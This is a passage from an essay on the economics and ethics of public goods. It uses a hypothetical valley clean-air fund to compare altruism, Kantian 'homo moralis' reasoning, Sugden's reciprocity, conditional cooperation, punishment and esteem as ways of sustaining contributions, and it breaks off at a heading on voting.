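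A follower of Stigler and Becker can still explain all of these results by adding a price for being seen to give and another for being the one who gives. But a reformer would need to know which price the norm had changed, and none of this evidence suggests that it changed the $99.50.

### Payments that weaken a moral motive

Paying people to give can lower their private cost and still make them give less, if it weakens their moral motive. Suppose a resident's *w* is $105, so she gives. The council then offers $10 to everyone who gives, which lowers her private cost to $89.50. If being paid makes the gift feel less like a duty and *w* falls to $80, she stops giving, even though giving would now cost her less. Dold and Petersen had this possibility in mind when they doubted that private and moral motives simply add up.

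Brekke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the self-image model, in which policy can change the ideal as well as the price. Bruvoll and Nyborg give the example of new machinery that can sort household waste centrally. An hour of sorting at home would then do less good, so their formula gives a lower amount that one would wish everybody to sort, and people who measure themselves against that amount sort less. A charge for waste collection might have the same effect if households took it to mean that somebody else was now handling the problem. Brekke and colleagues report survey answers on recycling and voluntary community work that are consistent with the model, but such answers could also fit other explanations.

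Evidence from charitable giving suggests that payment doesn't usually do this much damage. Elasticity estimates show that gifts rise when tax relief becomes more generous, whereas they would fall if relief weakened the motive to give more than it strengthened it. It may still matter who receives the money. In the United Kingdom, the government adds 25 pence to each pound that a taxpayer gives, and higher-rate taxpayers can also claim some money back for themselves. Andreoni and Payne describe a survey in which Scharf and Smith asked higher-rate donors how they would respond to either a larger addition to their gifts or a larger credit for themselves, chosen at random. The two offers were worth the same, but donors responded more to the addition. Being paid personally may weaken the motive to give, or the donors may not have realised that the offers were equivalent. In either case, the survey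 doesn't show that the personal credit made anyone give less.

### Whether people who give from duty want the tax

A resident who gives from duty may not support a compulsory contribution, even if it would clean far more air. *Individual Morality and Inequality* (López-Cantor, 2025) models two societies in which taxes can pay for a public good or for cash transfers, and raising taxes wastes some resources. In one society, everybody gives to the public good according to a Kantian rule, contributing what would be right if everyone acted on the same principle. In the other, nobody does. In the moral society, gifts already supply enough of the public good, so people want taxes only for the transfers and prefer a lower rate than people in the other society do.

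The result depends on everyone being moral. If all thousand valley residents already give, a compulsory $100 contribution adds the cost of inspectors without making the air cleaner. If only 600 give, the same rule brings in another 400 contributions, which are worth $200 to each resident. The 600 would pay no more than they already do, apart from the cost of enforcement, so they have good reason to want the rule.

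López-Cantor also compares 78 countries using surveys from 2004 to 2010, and finds that support for redistribution was lower on average where people said they were more willing to contribute to fighting pollution. We can infer little about the valley from this, because the comparison uses country averages and supporting redistribution is different from supporting a tax for clean air. The pattern looks different among individuals. He cites Enke and colleagues (2024), who found that people with more universalist values, who extend moral concern well beyond their own circle, were more likely both to give and to hold left-leaning political positions. But left-leaning people don't necessarily favour every tax.

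Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart came closer to the question in a 2007 experiment that Andreoni and Payne summarize. Some of each participant's $100 fee went to charity, sometimes by compulsion and sometimes only if the participant agreed. Brain activity indicated more pleasure when the transfer was voluntary, but participants preferred larger donations to smaller ones even when they had no choice. It seems people can enjoy giving without resenting a tax for the same purpose, although participants did not have to vote for one.

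Bruvoll and Nyborg interviewed people in Norway about a single good, the sorting of household waste. Most would rather leave the sorting to others, provided the environment didn't suffer, and most would pay something for this. On average they would pay the equivalent of $87 per tonne, which came to much less per hour than the average wage after tax. Sorting was evidently a burden to most of them, though a lighter one than paid work. But the questions were about a service for their own household, and someone who would pay for it might still vote against a tax that made everybody pay.

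## Similar motives, common aims and common duties

People can share a conviction in at least three ways, and not all of them help people act together. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant retold a remark attributed to King Francis I of France, that he wanted whatever his rival, the emperor Charles V, wanted. Each man wanted Milan for himself, so their shared desire brought them into conflict.

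The kings had similar motives because the same description fits what each of them wanted. People have a common aim if they want the same state of affairs, no matter who brings it about. They have a common duty if each believes that everyone, including herself, ought to contribute.

Similar motives do not help clean the valley's air. Each of the thousand residents would like to keep her own $100, and if they all do, the air stays dirty. A common aim could lead them all to give, and so could a common duty, but for a different reason.

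### How much a common aim has to count

Suppose every resident wants cleaner air for the whole valley, and counts a dollar's benefit to any other resident as worth *a* dollars to herself. Each dollar she gives is worth half a cent to her and half a cent to each of the 999 others. A lone gift is therefore worthwhile if

0.005(1 + 999*a*) ≥ 1

This holds once *a* reaches 199/999, or about 0.2, the same figure that Dold and Petersen's formula gave. If the fund did half as much good with each dollar, *a* would have to reach about 0.4.

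In a valley of 10,000 people where each gift still brought everyone 50 cents' worth of cleaner air, *a* would need to be only about 0.02. Someone who cares about every member's benefit has more reason to give in a large group than in a small one, as long as newcomers don't reduce the benefit each person gets. Olson, by contrast, expected large groups to do worse than small ones.

In this example, a resident's decision does not depend on whether her neighbours have the same aim. Her gift is worth 50 cents to each of them however many others give. If her *a* is 0.3, she gives even when they care only about themselves, and her private cost is the same either way.

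### Asking what would happen if others did the same

Someone who believes in a common duty might instead ask what would happen if other people acted as she does. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) models such a person in an encounter between two people. She maximises a weighted average of her actual payoff and the payoff she would get if the other person acted as she does. The weight on the imagined payoff is her degree of morality, κ (kappa). She is purely selfish if κ is zero, and if it is one she does whatever would be best for her if everyone did it, regardless of what others actually do. *Homo moralis goes to the voting booth* (Alger and Laslier, 2021) extends the model to larger groups, where she imagines that each other member copies her with probability κ.

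In the valley, a moralist of this kind who gives a dollar imagines that, on average, 999κ other residents give a dollar too. She would receive 0.005(1 + 999κ) dollars' worth of cleaner air, so she gives if κ is at least about 0.2. The altruist has the same threshold, although she counts the benefit of her dollar to the 999 other residents rather than the benefit of their dollars to her. The thresholds match because each resident's dollar is worth half a cent to every other resident.

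The moralist knows that the imagined gifts never arrive. In *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?*, Alger, Dierks and Laslier (2025) stress that such people have correct beliefs about what others will do and don't suppose that their own choices influence anyone. If the moralist gives alone, she loses $99.50, as the altruist does.

The moralist is also more self-centred than the altruist. Suppose a resident works outside the valley and gets nothing from cleaner air. As an altruist, she would still give, because her neighbours would gain $499.50. But if she applied the moralist's formula to her own position, she would keep her money, because even a valley full of clean air would not benefit her.

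Laslier (2021), in *Universalization and altruism*, avoids this problem by having people choose a plan before they know which position they will occupy. The resident then has to allow for the possibility that she will be the neighbour with weak lungs. Laslier proves that in two-person games, any plan that is stable among moralists who choose in this way is also stable among altruists who give each other's payoffs the same weight. A plan that is stable among altruists may not be stable among moralists, because a moralist also considers changing her conduct in both positions at once.

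### When extra gifts are worth less

In the valley example, the thousandth gift does as much good as the first, which is unusual. Altruists and moralists may still behave alike when extra gifts do less good, if residents can give any amount. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, show that where everyone gives the same amount, an altruist and a moralist with equal weights face the same condition for giving slightly more or slightly less, because a small increase in my gift then benefits you as much as the same increase in yours would benefit me.

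Altruists and moralists behave differently when the choice is all or nothing. Suppose 999 people are already giving, and each of the first 800 gifts is worth 60 cents to every resident, while each later gift is worth only 20 cents. The last resident's $100 would produce $200 of benefits, so as an altruist she gives only if her *a* is about 0.5 or more. As a moralist, she imagines some of the others keeping their money if she keeps hers. If her κ is 0.3, she pictures about 300 missing gifts. Losing the 200 later ones would cost her $40 and losing the 100 earlier ones $60, which together equal the $100 she could save. She therefore gives if her κ is about 0.3 or more.

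If later gifts do more good than earlier ones, altruism needs less weight than morality to sustain cooperation. In one such example from Laslier, altruists keep cooperating if they give each other's payoff a weight of a quarter, while moralists need a weight of a third. Alger and Weibull explain that, in general, an altruist who thinks of withdrawing considers how much she would hurt the other person, while a moralist considers how much she would lose if they both withdrew.

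Their earlier paper also gives an evolutionary reason to expect some people to be moralists. In Alger and Weibull's model, people meet in pairs, and those with better payoffs pass on their preferences more often. The stable degree of morality then equals the extent to which people are more likely to meet others of their own type. This is one half for siblings and zero for strangers who meet at random. The result gives some reason to expect a κ of 0.2 in a village of relatives, but very little in a valley whose residents mix at random.

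### When other people's gifts replace one's own

If each extra gift does less good than the last, people with a common aim have a reason to give less when others give more. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyses economists' older model of charity, in which givers care about the total supply of the good but not about who pays for it. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) uses a simple case of this kind, in which a person's well-being is the size of the shared fund multiplied by what she has left to spend on herself.

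Moving a dollar from her own spending to the fund raises that product only while her spending exceeds the fund, so she stops giving when the two are equal. If her income is $80,000 and others have given $20,000, she gives $30,000, which brings the fund to $50,000 and leaves $50,000 for herself. If others have given $40,000, she gives only $20,000. Anyone whose income is smaller than the fund gives nothing.

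Now suppose incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000. The table gives the results for groups of different sizes.

| People in the group | People who give | Size of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | $86,800 |
| 1,000 | 44 | $95,600 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,400 | $99,900 |

All one million people value the fund, but more than 99 percent of them free ride, and the fund is smaller than the income of its richest supporter. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that, in general, the fraction of people who give falls to zero as the economy grows. In his later paper on crowding out, Andreoni observed that the model is unlikely to describe National Public Radio or the American Red Cross.

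The model also predicts that taking $1,000 from one giver and handing it to another will leave the fund unchanged, since the first gives $1,000 less and the second $1,000 more. Bernheim and Bagwell argued in 1988 that the theory implies far more of this neutrality than is plausible. Real donors must therefore have another motive too, such as warm glow or a sense of duty.

This is a serious objection to relying on common aims, but it depends on how people value the good. In Grillo's formula, a person values a fund of a given size the same whether it serves a hundred people or a million. That may be true of a museum donor, but a valley resident who cares about each neighbour's health will value clean air more as the valley's population grows, because it protects more people she cares about.

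Alger and Weibull use a game that allows for this. Each member's benefit is the square root of total contributions, and giving *x* costs her *x*². In groups of 10, 100 and 1,000, selfish members each give about 0.18, 0.09 and 0.04. Members who put a weight of 0.2 on everyone else's payoff each give about 0.37, 0.65 and 1.36. Their contributions rise with group size even though each extra unit of the good is worth less than the one before.

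A duty to do what one would want everyone to do can sustain contributions better than a concern for the total. Suppose a thousand people each have $60,000, and their well-being again follows Grillo's formula. If they respond to one another's gifts, each gives about $60. But each would like everybody to give $30,000, and a full moralist gives that much whatever the others do. The figure is so high only because the formula makes the fund as important as everything else a person could buy. Jean-Jacques Laffont described this kind of reasoning in 1975 and found that identical people who follow it supply the efficient amount of a public good without a tax.

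Someone who thinks only of doing her part may also give when she shouldn't. She may go on contributing after the fund has all the money it can use, when someone who cares about the air would spend her $100 elsewhere. She also gives when nobody else does, even if the project needs hundreds of contributors to achieve anything.

### Moralities that defeat themselves

Derek Parfit gave a more general argument for common aims in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a morality agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. "Every child should be healthy" is an agent-neutral aim. If each parent ought to care most about the health of her own child, parents have different aims, though their motives are similar.

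Parfit pointed out that an agent-relative morality can be directly collectively self-defeating, which means that if everyone successfully follows it, each person thereby achieves her own moral aims less well than if no one had followed it. Suppose each of the valley's thousand residents has one child and thinks she should do the best she can for that child. She can spend $100 on a tutor for her own child or give it to the clean-air fund, which brings every child 50 cents' worth of benefit. Each parent hires the tutor. Although no parent is selfish or careless, every child ends up $400 worse off than if all the parents had given, with $100 worth of lessons instead of $500 worth of cleaner air.

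If the parents counted every child equally, each would see that her gift did $500 worth of good, while the tutor did only $100 worth. They would all give, and their common aim would not set them against one another. Parfit concluded that an agent-neutral morality can't be directly self-defeating in this way.

But people with a common aim can still fail to achieve it. Suppose the valley can clean its air with filters or with a belt of trees, and either project needs 600 gifts of $100 before it does any good. All thousand residents care only about clean air, but 520 believe in filters and 480 in trees. If each gives $100 to the project she believes in, they spend $100,000 and the air stays as dirty as before. Vanberg and Buchanan would say that the residents have the same interests but different theories about how to clean the air.

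The residents can all end up giving nothing even if they agree on filters. When nobody else is giving, one $100 gift achieves nothing, so a resident who keeps her money does no worse by the common aim than if she gave it. Parfit's conclusion still holds, because if exactly 600 residents gave, they would also be doing the best they could for their common aim, and would achieve it. Their morality allows that result but doesn't guarantee it.

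They then face a coordination problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from a collective action problem. In a coordination problem, people miss a result that would benefit them all because they lack information. For example, two friends agree to meet at the cathedral, but one goes to St Patrick's and the other to St Brendan's. A telephone call would solve their problem. In a collective action problem, people miss the result because each person's interest, as she sees it, conflicts with the others'. A call wouldn't have helped Francis and Charles, because their interests conflicted in this way.

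Disagreement about means is therefore easier to settle than a conflict of aims. If 599 people have backed the filters, a supporter of trees who cares only about the air has a strong reason to join them, even if she thinks trees would have been better. This also limits the damage from the scattered efforts that worried Levy, as long as people can see what others support and don't care which project gets the credit.

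Parfit's argument doesn't show that a morality has to be agent-neutral to succeed. Suppose each resident's only moral aim is to give her own $100. Her neighbour has a different aim, to give his own $100, but if all thousand residents succeed, each ends up $400 better off. This duty works because people fulfil it by benefiting one another, whereas the parents fulfil theirs by keeping resources from one another's children.

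### What each person owes

A common duty to do one's part leaves open what that part is. In the valley example, everyone has the same income and gets the same benefit, so $100 each seems the obvious answer. Grillo considers two people with incomes of 1 and 3 whose well-being follows the formula above. His examples and his proposal for equal gains lead to these results:

| Arrangement | Poorer person gives | Richer person gives | Poorer person's well-being | Richer person's well-being |
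|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each responds to the other's gift | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Each gives half her income | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Both gain equally from cooperating | 0.1875 | 1.8125 | 1.625 | 2.375 |

Giving the same share of income looks fair and produces an efficient amount of the public good, but it leaves the poorer person worse off than if neither had tried to cooperate, because she could then have ridden free on the richer person's contribution. Grillo therefore suggests that two people act alike when their contributions bring them equal gains over what they would have had without cooperation. Everyone then benefits, though the rule requires people to compare one person's gain with another's. A poorer person might also object that it takes the existing distribution of income for granted.

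People can also disagree about whose conduct to imagine. Suppose 150 of the thousand residents own wood stoves. A stove owner with a κ of one gives her $100 if she imagines all thousand residents giving, because she pictures $500 worth of cleaner air for herself. If she imagines only the stove owners giving, she pictures $75 worth and keeps her money. Alger and colleagues find a similar effect in a model of elections in which the losing side keeps some power. People who are put off by the cost of voting still turn out on both sides when they imagine only their fellow supporters acting as they do, but only one side's turn out when they imagine all such voters on either side doing so.

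Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, had participants contribute to a common pot in groups of three. In some groups the members were alike, while in others one member had more money or gained more from the pot. When members could not punish one another, contributions fell towards zero in every kind of group. When they could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions rose, and members in different positions came to give different amounts. The pattern of punishment showed that groups were enforcing these differences. Their standards depended more on what each member could afford to contribute than on equalising earnings.

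Nikos Nikiforakis, Charles Noussair and Tom Wilkening (2012) found in *Normative Conflict and Feuds* that enforcing a standard can be expensive when more than one seems reasonable and people can retaliate. They compared groups with one obvious rule of fair contribution to groups with several plausible rules, and let punished members retaliate. Punishment was much more likely to start a feud when several rules were plausible. The possibility of a feud kept contributions up, but the cost of feuding cancelled out all the gains from greater cooperation.

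In both experiments, the experimenters assigned the positions that caused the conflict, so the results may understate how bitterly people fight over standards they already hold. The groups were also small enough for members to respond to one another's contributions, which a thousand valley residents could hardly do. Still, if the residents all believed in doing their part, but the poorer ones thought that meant a share of income and the richer ones thought it meant $100 each, each side could accuse the other of free riding. A general rule could fix what everyone owed, but the residents would have to settle the same argument before adopting it.

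## How a shared norm changes what each person expects of others

A resident's willingness to give may depend on what she expects her neighbours to do. She might pay $100 if she expects most of the valley to pay, but keep her money if she expects to pay alone. A shared norm can influence her decision by giving her reason to expect that others will do their part.

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms partly by what people expect of one another. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know about it and prefer to follow it provided that enough others follow it too, and that enough others think they ought to follow it (and may penalise them if they don't). Bicchieri calls a person's belief that others follow the rule an empirical expectation, and the belief that others think she ought to follow it a normative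 expectation.

A norm in this sense can exist without anybody following it. If all thousand residents would give on these conditions, but each believes that the others will keep their money, the valley has a norm of giving, yet nobody gives and the air stays dirty. In 2009, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested what happens when the two expectations conflict by having participants divide money with a stranger. Participants' choices depended more on what they believed others had done than on what they believed others approved of. So if the residents all praise giving but nobody has seen anyone give, the praise may have little effect.

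### Sugden's principle of reciprocity

In *Reciprocity*, Sugden (1984) proposed a moral duty that depends on other people's conduct. He thought the Kantian duty to give whatever you would want everyone to give was too demanding. Someone who knows that nobody else will contribute can fairly ask why she should help people who refuse to help her, and none of them can fairly reproach her. She has a much weaker excuse if everyone else has contributed.

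His principle applies to any group a person belongs to. Suppose every other member contributes at least a certain amount. If she would most like everyone, including herself, to contribute that much or more, she owes the group at least that amount. The principle never requires her to give more than the others do. But any set of people can count as a group, including the set of those who contribute, so she can't excuse herself by pointing to a few neighbours who refuse.

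In the valley, this puts the threshold at 201 contributors. If 150 people each gave $100, each would get back $75 worth of cleaner air, and they would all have done better to keep their money. If 201 people gave, each would get back $100.50. A resident who accepts the principle therefore owes her $100 once 200 others have given theirs, even if the remaining 799 give nothing.

If residents can give any amount up to $100 and they all accept the principle, every common amount from nothing to $100 is stable. If everyone gives $40, for example, each person is obliged to give $40 but no more. Sugden proved that when people are identical, only the highest of these stable amounts is efficient, and all the others supply too little of the good. When people differ, efficiency is possible only if they would all choose the same amount for everyone to give, which would be a remarkable coincidence. He therefore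 expected communities with similar incomes and tastes to supply public goods better than mixed ones. Buchanan had reached a similar conclusion by arguing that small, homogeneous communities inspire more loyalty, but in Sugden's theory it holds even if people in mixed communities are just as conscientious.

The theory also helps explain which causes people support. Parents give to the playgroup their own children attend, although someone with $20 to give and an equal concern for everyone's welfare would probably send it to famine relief, where it does more good. Under Sugden's principle, a person owes something only to those whose efforts benefit her. The principle also implies that she may give more when others give more, whereas someone who cares only about the total supply of a good would give less.

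Many economists have since described reciprocity as a desire to be kind to people who are kind and unkind to people who are not. *Reciprocity and Participation Problem* explains that this desire also makes people contribute more when others do. Sugden's *Reciprocity as mutual benefit* instead defines reciprocity as playing one's expected part in an arrangement that benefits everyone involved. On that definition, a person only has to know what her neighbours expect of her, without judging whether they meant well.

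### From a dilemma to a problem of assurance

Suppose every resident accepts Sugden's principle and would feel guilt as bad as losing $150 if she broke it. Each chooses between giving $100 and giving nothing. The table adds this guilt to the results from the original example.

| Others who give | Her result if she gives | If she keeps her money, before guilt | If she keeps her money, after guilt |
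|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$99.50 | $0 | $0 |
| 150 | −$24.50 | $75 | $75 |
| 200 | $0.50 | $100 | −$50 |
| 999 | $400 | $499.50 | $349.50 |

She prefers to give if the other 999 give, and to keep her money if nobody else gives. The valley therefore has a good equilibrium, in which everybody gives, and a bad one, in which nobody does. In an equilibrium, no one would gain by changing only her own choice. Sugden, following Amartya Sen, calls this an assurance problem. People hold back only because they lack assurance that the others will contribute, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they hold back even when they know that everyone else will.

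Her private cost is $99.50 in every row, so the norm has not made giving cheaper. It has given her a motive that depends on her neighbours. She would lose that motive if they lost interest, just as she would lose a saving that depended on their conduct.

Now suppose she is unsure whether nearly all the others will give or nearly none will. Giving is the better choice if the chance that they will give, multiplied by $150, is more than $99.50, so she needs to think the chance is above about 66 percent. If every resident puts it at 60 percent, all thousand keep their money, although each would have given if she were sure the others would. If a public meeting raised everyone's estimate to 70 percent, they would all give and the air would be cleaned, even if nobody's morals changed.

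Sugden acknowledged that his theory doesn't explain how people escape the bad equilibrium. He saw this as a strength, because voluntary effort supports lifeboats and blood banks but fails to supply many other goods, whereas a theory of unconditional duty would predict that it supplies them all.

*Indivisibility, Probability and Game Theory*, a reply to Sugden, disputes his premise that public goods present a prisoner's dilemma and that only motives beyond self-interest can explain voluntary giving. The objection is fair for projects that need a minimum number of contributors. Suppose air filters need 600 gifts of $100 and are worth $500 to each resident. A selfish woman who knows that exactly 599 others have given will give the last $100. But she rarely knows this. If each of her neighbours independently has a 60 percent chance of giving, the chance that exactly 599 do is under 3 percent,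 and it would have to be at least 20 percent for her gift to be worth $100 to her. In a large group, self-interest is enough to fund such a project only if someone first organises the contributors.

### Buchanan's argument from large numbers

Buchanan doubted that moral rules could survive in large groups. In his 1965 article "Ethical Rules, Expected Values, and Large Numbers", he imagined a person choosing between a moral law, which she would like everyone to follow, and a private maxim of doing whatever suits her. In a small group, her choice may influence the others, so she has reason to follow the law as an example to them. As the group grows, her influence fades, until she treats other people's conduct as something she can't change. She then follows the private maxim, and so does everyone else, although they would all prefer that everyone followed the law.

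In a group of ten where a $100 gift brings $50 to each member, a woman who gives $100 loses $50 overall. If her example persuades one other member to give, as it often can, she gets the $50 back. In the valley, each neighbour she persuades brings her only 50 cents, so she would have to persuade 199 people to recover her $99.50, and one person's example can hardly ever do that.

Conditional cooperators contribute if they expect enough others to contribute, whether or not they have influenced them. This contradicts Buchanan's premise that a person will abandon the moral law once her conduct has no influence on other people's. If a conditional cooperator expects 900 neighbours to give, she gives too, even though all 900 would have given without her. Group size alone therefore doesn't destroy the good equilibrium. A larger group may even withstand small lapses better, since one person's failure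 to contribute cuts the share of contributors from 100 to 90 percent in a group of ten, but only to 99.9 percent in the valley.

Buchanan's other premise, that one person in a large group can't influence the rest, still holds, and it matters most when the valley is in the bad equilibrium. A resident who gives first loses $99.50 and persuades almost nobody else to give. In a group of ten, a few friends could agree to start giving together. In the valley, 201 people have to start at the same time before any of them gains, so somebody has to organize them and bear the cost of doing so.

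### What contributors do in experiments

In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published an experiment that measured conditional cooperation directly. They put 44 participants into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. A participant earned one unit for each token she kept, while each token she put in a common pot earned every member of the group 0.4 units. Each participant chose a contribution and also filled in a table showing how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. A random draw decided whose table would count, so careless answers could cost money. Each group played only once, so participants had no reason to build a reputation.

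About half the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more, though most of them gave somewhat less than the others' average. About 30 percent gave nothing, whatever the others did. Another 14 percent raised their contributions with the others' up to a point and then lowered them, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

These proportions help to explain why contributions in experiments with repeated rounds usually begin at around half of what participants have and then fall. Suppose 300 valley residents never give, while the other 700 give the full $100 in the first year and afterwards match the previous year's average gift. The average is $70 in the first year, $49 in the second, about $34 in the third and less than $3 by the tenth. In a later experiment with 140 participants, Fischbacher and Gächter found that contributions fall mainly because people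 match others only in part, so some decline is likely even when nobody free rides completely.

This decline doesn't fit Sugden's principle very well. With the payoffs in the 2001 experiment, three contributors still gain from one another's tokens when the fourth member gives nothing, since each gets back 1.2 tokens when all three put in one. Under Sugden's principle, they owe it to one another to keep contributing. Real participants seem to respond to the group's average, which includes free riders, and withdraw support from people who are still contributing. Perhaps they can't stop helping the free rider without also stopping their help to everyone else.

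Some apparent conditional cooperation may also result from confusion. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West reported that many participants matched contributions even when they knew they were playing with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity. Those participants can't have been acting out of fairness to their partners. They may have misunderstood the payoffs, or followed a habit that serves them well among people. The experiments are therefore better evidence of behavior than of motives, and the 50 percent figure may overstate how many people feel a duty to reciprocate.

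### When people misjudge one another

Conditional cooperators who underestimate their neighbours' willingness to contribute can remain in the bad equilibrium by mistake. A survey that Peter Andre and colleagues published in 2024 suggests that this happens with climate change. They asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine percent said yes, but on average respondents guessed that only 43 percent of their compatriots would.

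In the valley example, correcting an error of that size could carry the residents past the 66 percent they need. But people can say yes in a survey without paying anything. If many of those who said yes would not pay, the pessimists' estimates may have been closer to their compatriots' actual conduct than the survey results were. Telling people that most of their neighbours support a cause could then raise contributions for a year, until they notice how few have paid.

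In *Why people follow rules* (2025), Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo tested how far people follow rules without any such expectation of benefit, using online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic version, obeying an arbitrary rule cost participants money, breaking it hurt nobody, and they acted alone and anonymously. Between 55 and 70 percent still obeyed. Respect for rules as such could help get residents to comply with a compulsory contribution once the valley has one, but it would help less before then, when they have no rule to obey.

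Tormos and Nastina (2026), in *From Self-Interest to Collective Good*, tested whether a short moral message changes how people judge free riding. They surveyed 2,023 internet users in Catalonia, randomly assigned to four groups of about 500. The first group read that great things happen when people follow social rules, with the example of millions of drivers who mostly respect speed limits and traffic signals. The second read about the thousands of volunteers at the 1992 Barcelona Olympics, and the third about entrepreneurs who had succeeded by setting aside some of society's limits. The fourth read nothing. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how justifiable it was to cheat on taxes, dodge fares, claim benefits without being entitled to them, use contacts to skip a medical waiting list, or avoid sales tax.

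The message about rules clearly reduced people's tolerance of free riding. The message about volunteers reduced it less, and the one about entrepreneurs did not increase it. Tormos and Nastina attribute the first message's effect to respect for authority and social order, and found that it worked partly by making people put the collective ahead of the individual. But the message also described most drivers as obeying the rules, whereas the Olympic volunteers were an unusual minority, so it may have worked by changing what readers expected of other people. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it measured opinions about fare-dodging rather than behavior.

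### Paying to punish

Punishment can keep a norm going when free riders would otherwise drive down contributions. In 2002, Fehr and Gächter reported an experiment with 240 students, who played in groups of four with the same payoffs as in the 2001 experiment. The groups changed after every round so that no two people met twice. In six rounds, participants could pay to punish the others after seeing what each had contributed. Each unit spent on punishment took three units from the person punished. In six other rounds, they could not punish anyone.

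In the last round without punishment, about three-quarters of the participants gave 5 tokens or fewer out of 20. In the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters gave 15 or more. Eighty-four percent punished somebody at least once, although none of them could gain from it, since they would never meet that person again and the improvement in the free rider's behaviour benefited strangers.

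Punishment doesn't always support a helpful norm. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 cities around the world, and reported in 2008 that participants in some cities also punished people who had contributed more than the punisher had. Where this was common, the option to punish raised contributions little or not at all.

Punishing someone in a real community takes more than giving up a few tokens, as in an experiment. Suppose a valley resident can shame a neighbour into giving his $100, but she would pay $10 to avoid the unpleasant evening of quarrelling. His gift would bring the whole valley $500 worth of cleaner air, of which her share is worth 50 cents. Enforcing the norm is therefore itself a public good, and a selfish resident would leave it to somebody else because her net private cost is $9.50.

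Buchanan was among those who raised the second-order free-rider problem, which Brennan later took up with the philosopher Philip Pettit. As Brennan and Pettit put the objection in *The hidden economy of esteem* (2000), if free riding explains why people don't keep the streets clean, even though they would all prefer clean streets, it also explains why they have no effective norm against littering. An appeal to norms then only moves the problem from picking up litter to rebuking those who drop it.

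Fehr and Gächter's results weaken the objection, because many participants paid to punish when a selfish person would not have. Enforcing the norm also often costs less than contributing. A resident's conviction must be worth more than $99.50 to them before they contribute, but only $9.50 before they start the quarrel. Enforcers have few quarrels once most people comply, but free riding is widespread when a campaign to establish the norm begins, and each early enforcer may face hundreds of free riders.

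### Esteem that costs nothing to give

Brennan and Pettit replied that people can enforce a norm without doing anything. People care what others think of them, and others form opinions without effort. A resident who sees her neighbour drop litter thinks less of him whether she wants to or not. Disapproving requires no sacrifice from her, so she has no reason to leave it to someone else. If he can guess what she would think, that may be enough to make him use the bin.

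Disapproval is a strong explanation of how a shared norm is enforced where people can easily see one another's conduct. It also explains how enforcement can grow with a group's size, since a thousand onlookers can disapprove as easily as ten. An experiment by David Masclet, Charles Noussair, Steven Tucker and Marie-Claire Villeval, published in 2003, gives this explanation some support. Participants could send one another points that expressed disapproval but took away no money. At first these points raised contributions about as much as fines did, but over time fines kept contributions higher. Disapproval seems to have an effect of its own, but the effect seems to need some other backing to last.

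Gifts to the clean-air fund are harder to see than litter, and neighbours may need considerable effort to learn who gave. Suppose a resident would dislike her neighbours' low opinion as much as losing $130. The risk of their disapproval outweighs her private cost of $99.50 only if the chance that they find out she didn't give is above about 77 percent. If she can hand in a sealed envelope, they have almost no chance of finding out, so their esteem gives her almost no reason to put $100 in it.

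Sometimes one person can cheaply show everyone how others have behaved. Suppose it costs $50 to print a list of everyone who gave. If the list brings in 150 more gifts, it is worth $75 to the person who pays for it, so even a selfish resident would print it. By contrast, she would lose $9.50 by quarrelling with a single neighbour. But people can adapt to what the list shows. If it gives names without amounts, a resident can get on it by giving a dollar, and if it records pledges, she can pledge $100 and never pay.

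Esteem also depends on what people already expect. Where nobody gives, nobody thinks less of a neighbour for keeping his money, so esteem can support the good equilibrium without helping the valley reach it. Nor does esteem explain all giving, since the students in Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' experiment gave about $20 each when no one could trace their gifts. Where conduct is hidden, the valley has to rely on motives like theirs or pay for inspection. Work on the rules is often easier to see than compliance with them. When a resident argues for the compulsory contribution at a public meeting, her neighbours see it and lose nothing by admiring her, but they may never learn whether she later pays what she owes.

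## The voter analogy: why supporting a public good by vote can be cheap

A valley resident who puts $100 in the clean-air fund has spent the money whatever her neighbours do. If she votes for a compulsory $100 contribution instead, she pays only if the rule passes, and then everybody else does too. Voting for clean air therefore looks much cheaper than giving to it. This makes the voter a natural example for anyone who thinks, as Brennan and Buchanan did, that people can follow a shared norm without giving up much when they choose general rules.

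Voting for a public good can require little sacrifice because the rule makes other people contribute as well, because one vote seldom decides the result, or because the voter can't foresee whether the rule will burden her. These reasons often occur together, but they don't all make it easier to act on the same motives.

### When everyone else pays too

The compulsory contribution leaves most residents $400 better off, so they can support it from self-interest alone. It is easier to see how applying the rule to everyone affects a moral motive if we consider a resident who works outside the valley and gets nothing from cleaner air. She loses $100 whether she gives it voluntarily or pays it under the rule.

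She would give alone only if a neighbour's dollar mattered to her about 0.2 times as much as her own. The rule brings each of her 999 neighbours a gain of $400, or $399,600 in all, so she favours it if a neighbour's dollar matters to her more than

100 / 399,600 ≈ 0.00025

times as much as her own. She gives up the same $100, but her neighbours gain 800 times as much.

This calculation doesn't depend on voting. A mayor who could impose the contribution by decree, and who also worked outside the valley, would face the same comparison. The fact that a rule applies to everyone can also be a reason to oppose it. If each $100 contribution gave every resident only 5 cents' worth of cleaner air, universal payment would leave everyone at least $50 worse off, and a resident who cared about her neighbours would have even more reason to oppose it.

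### One vote among a million

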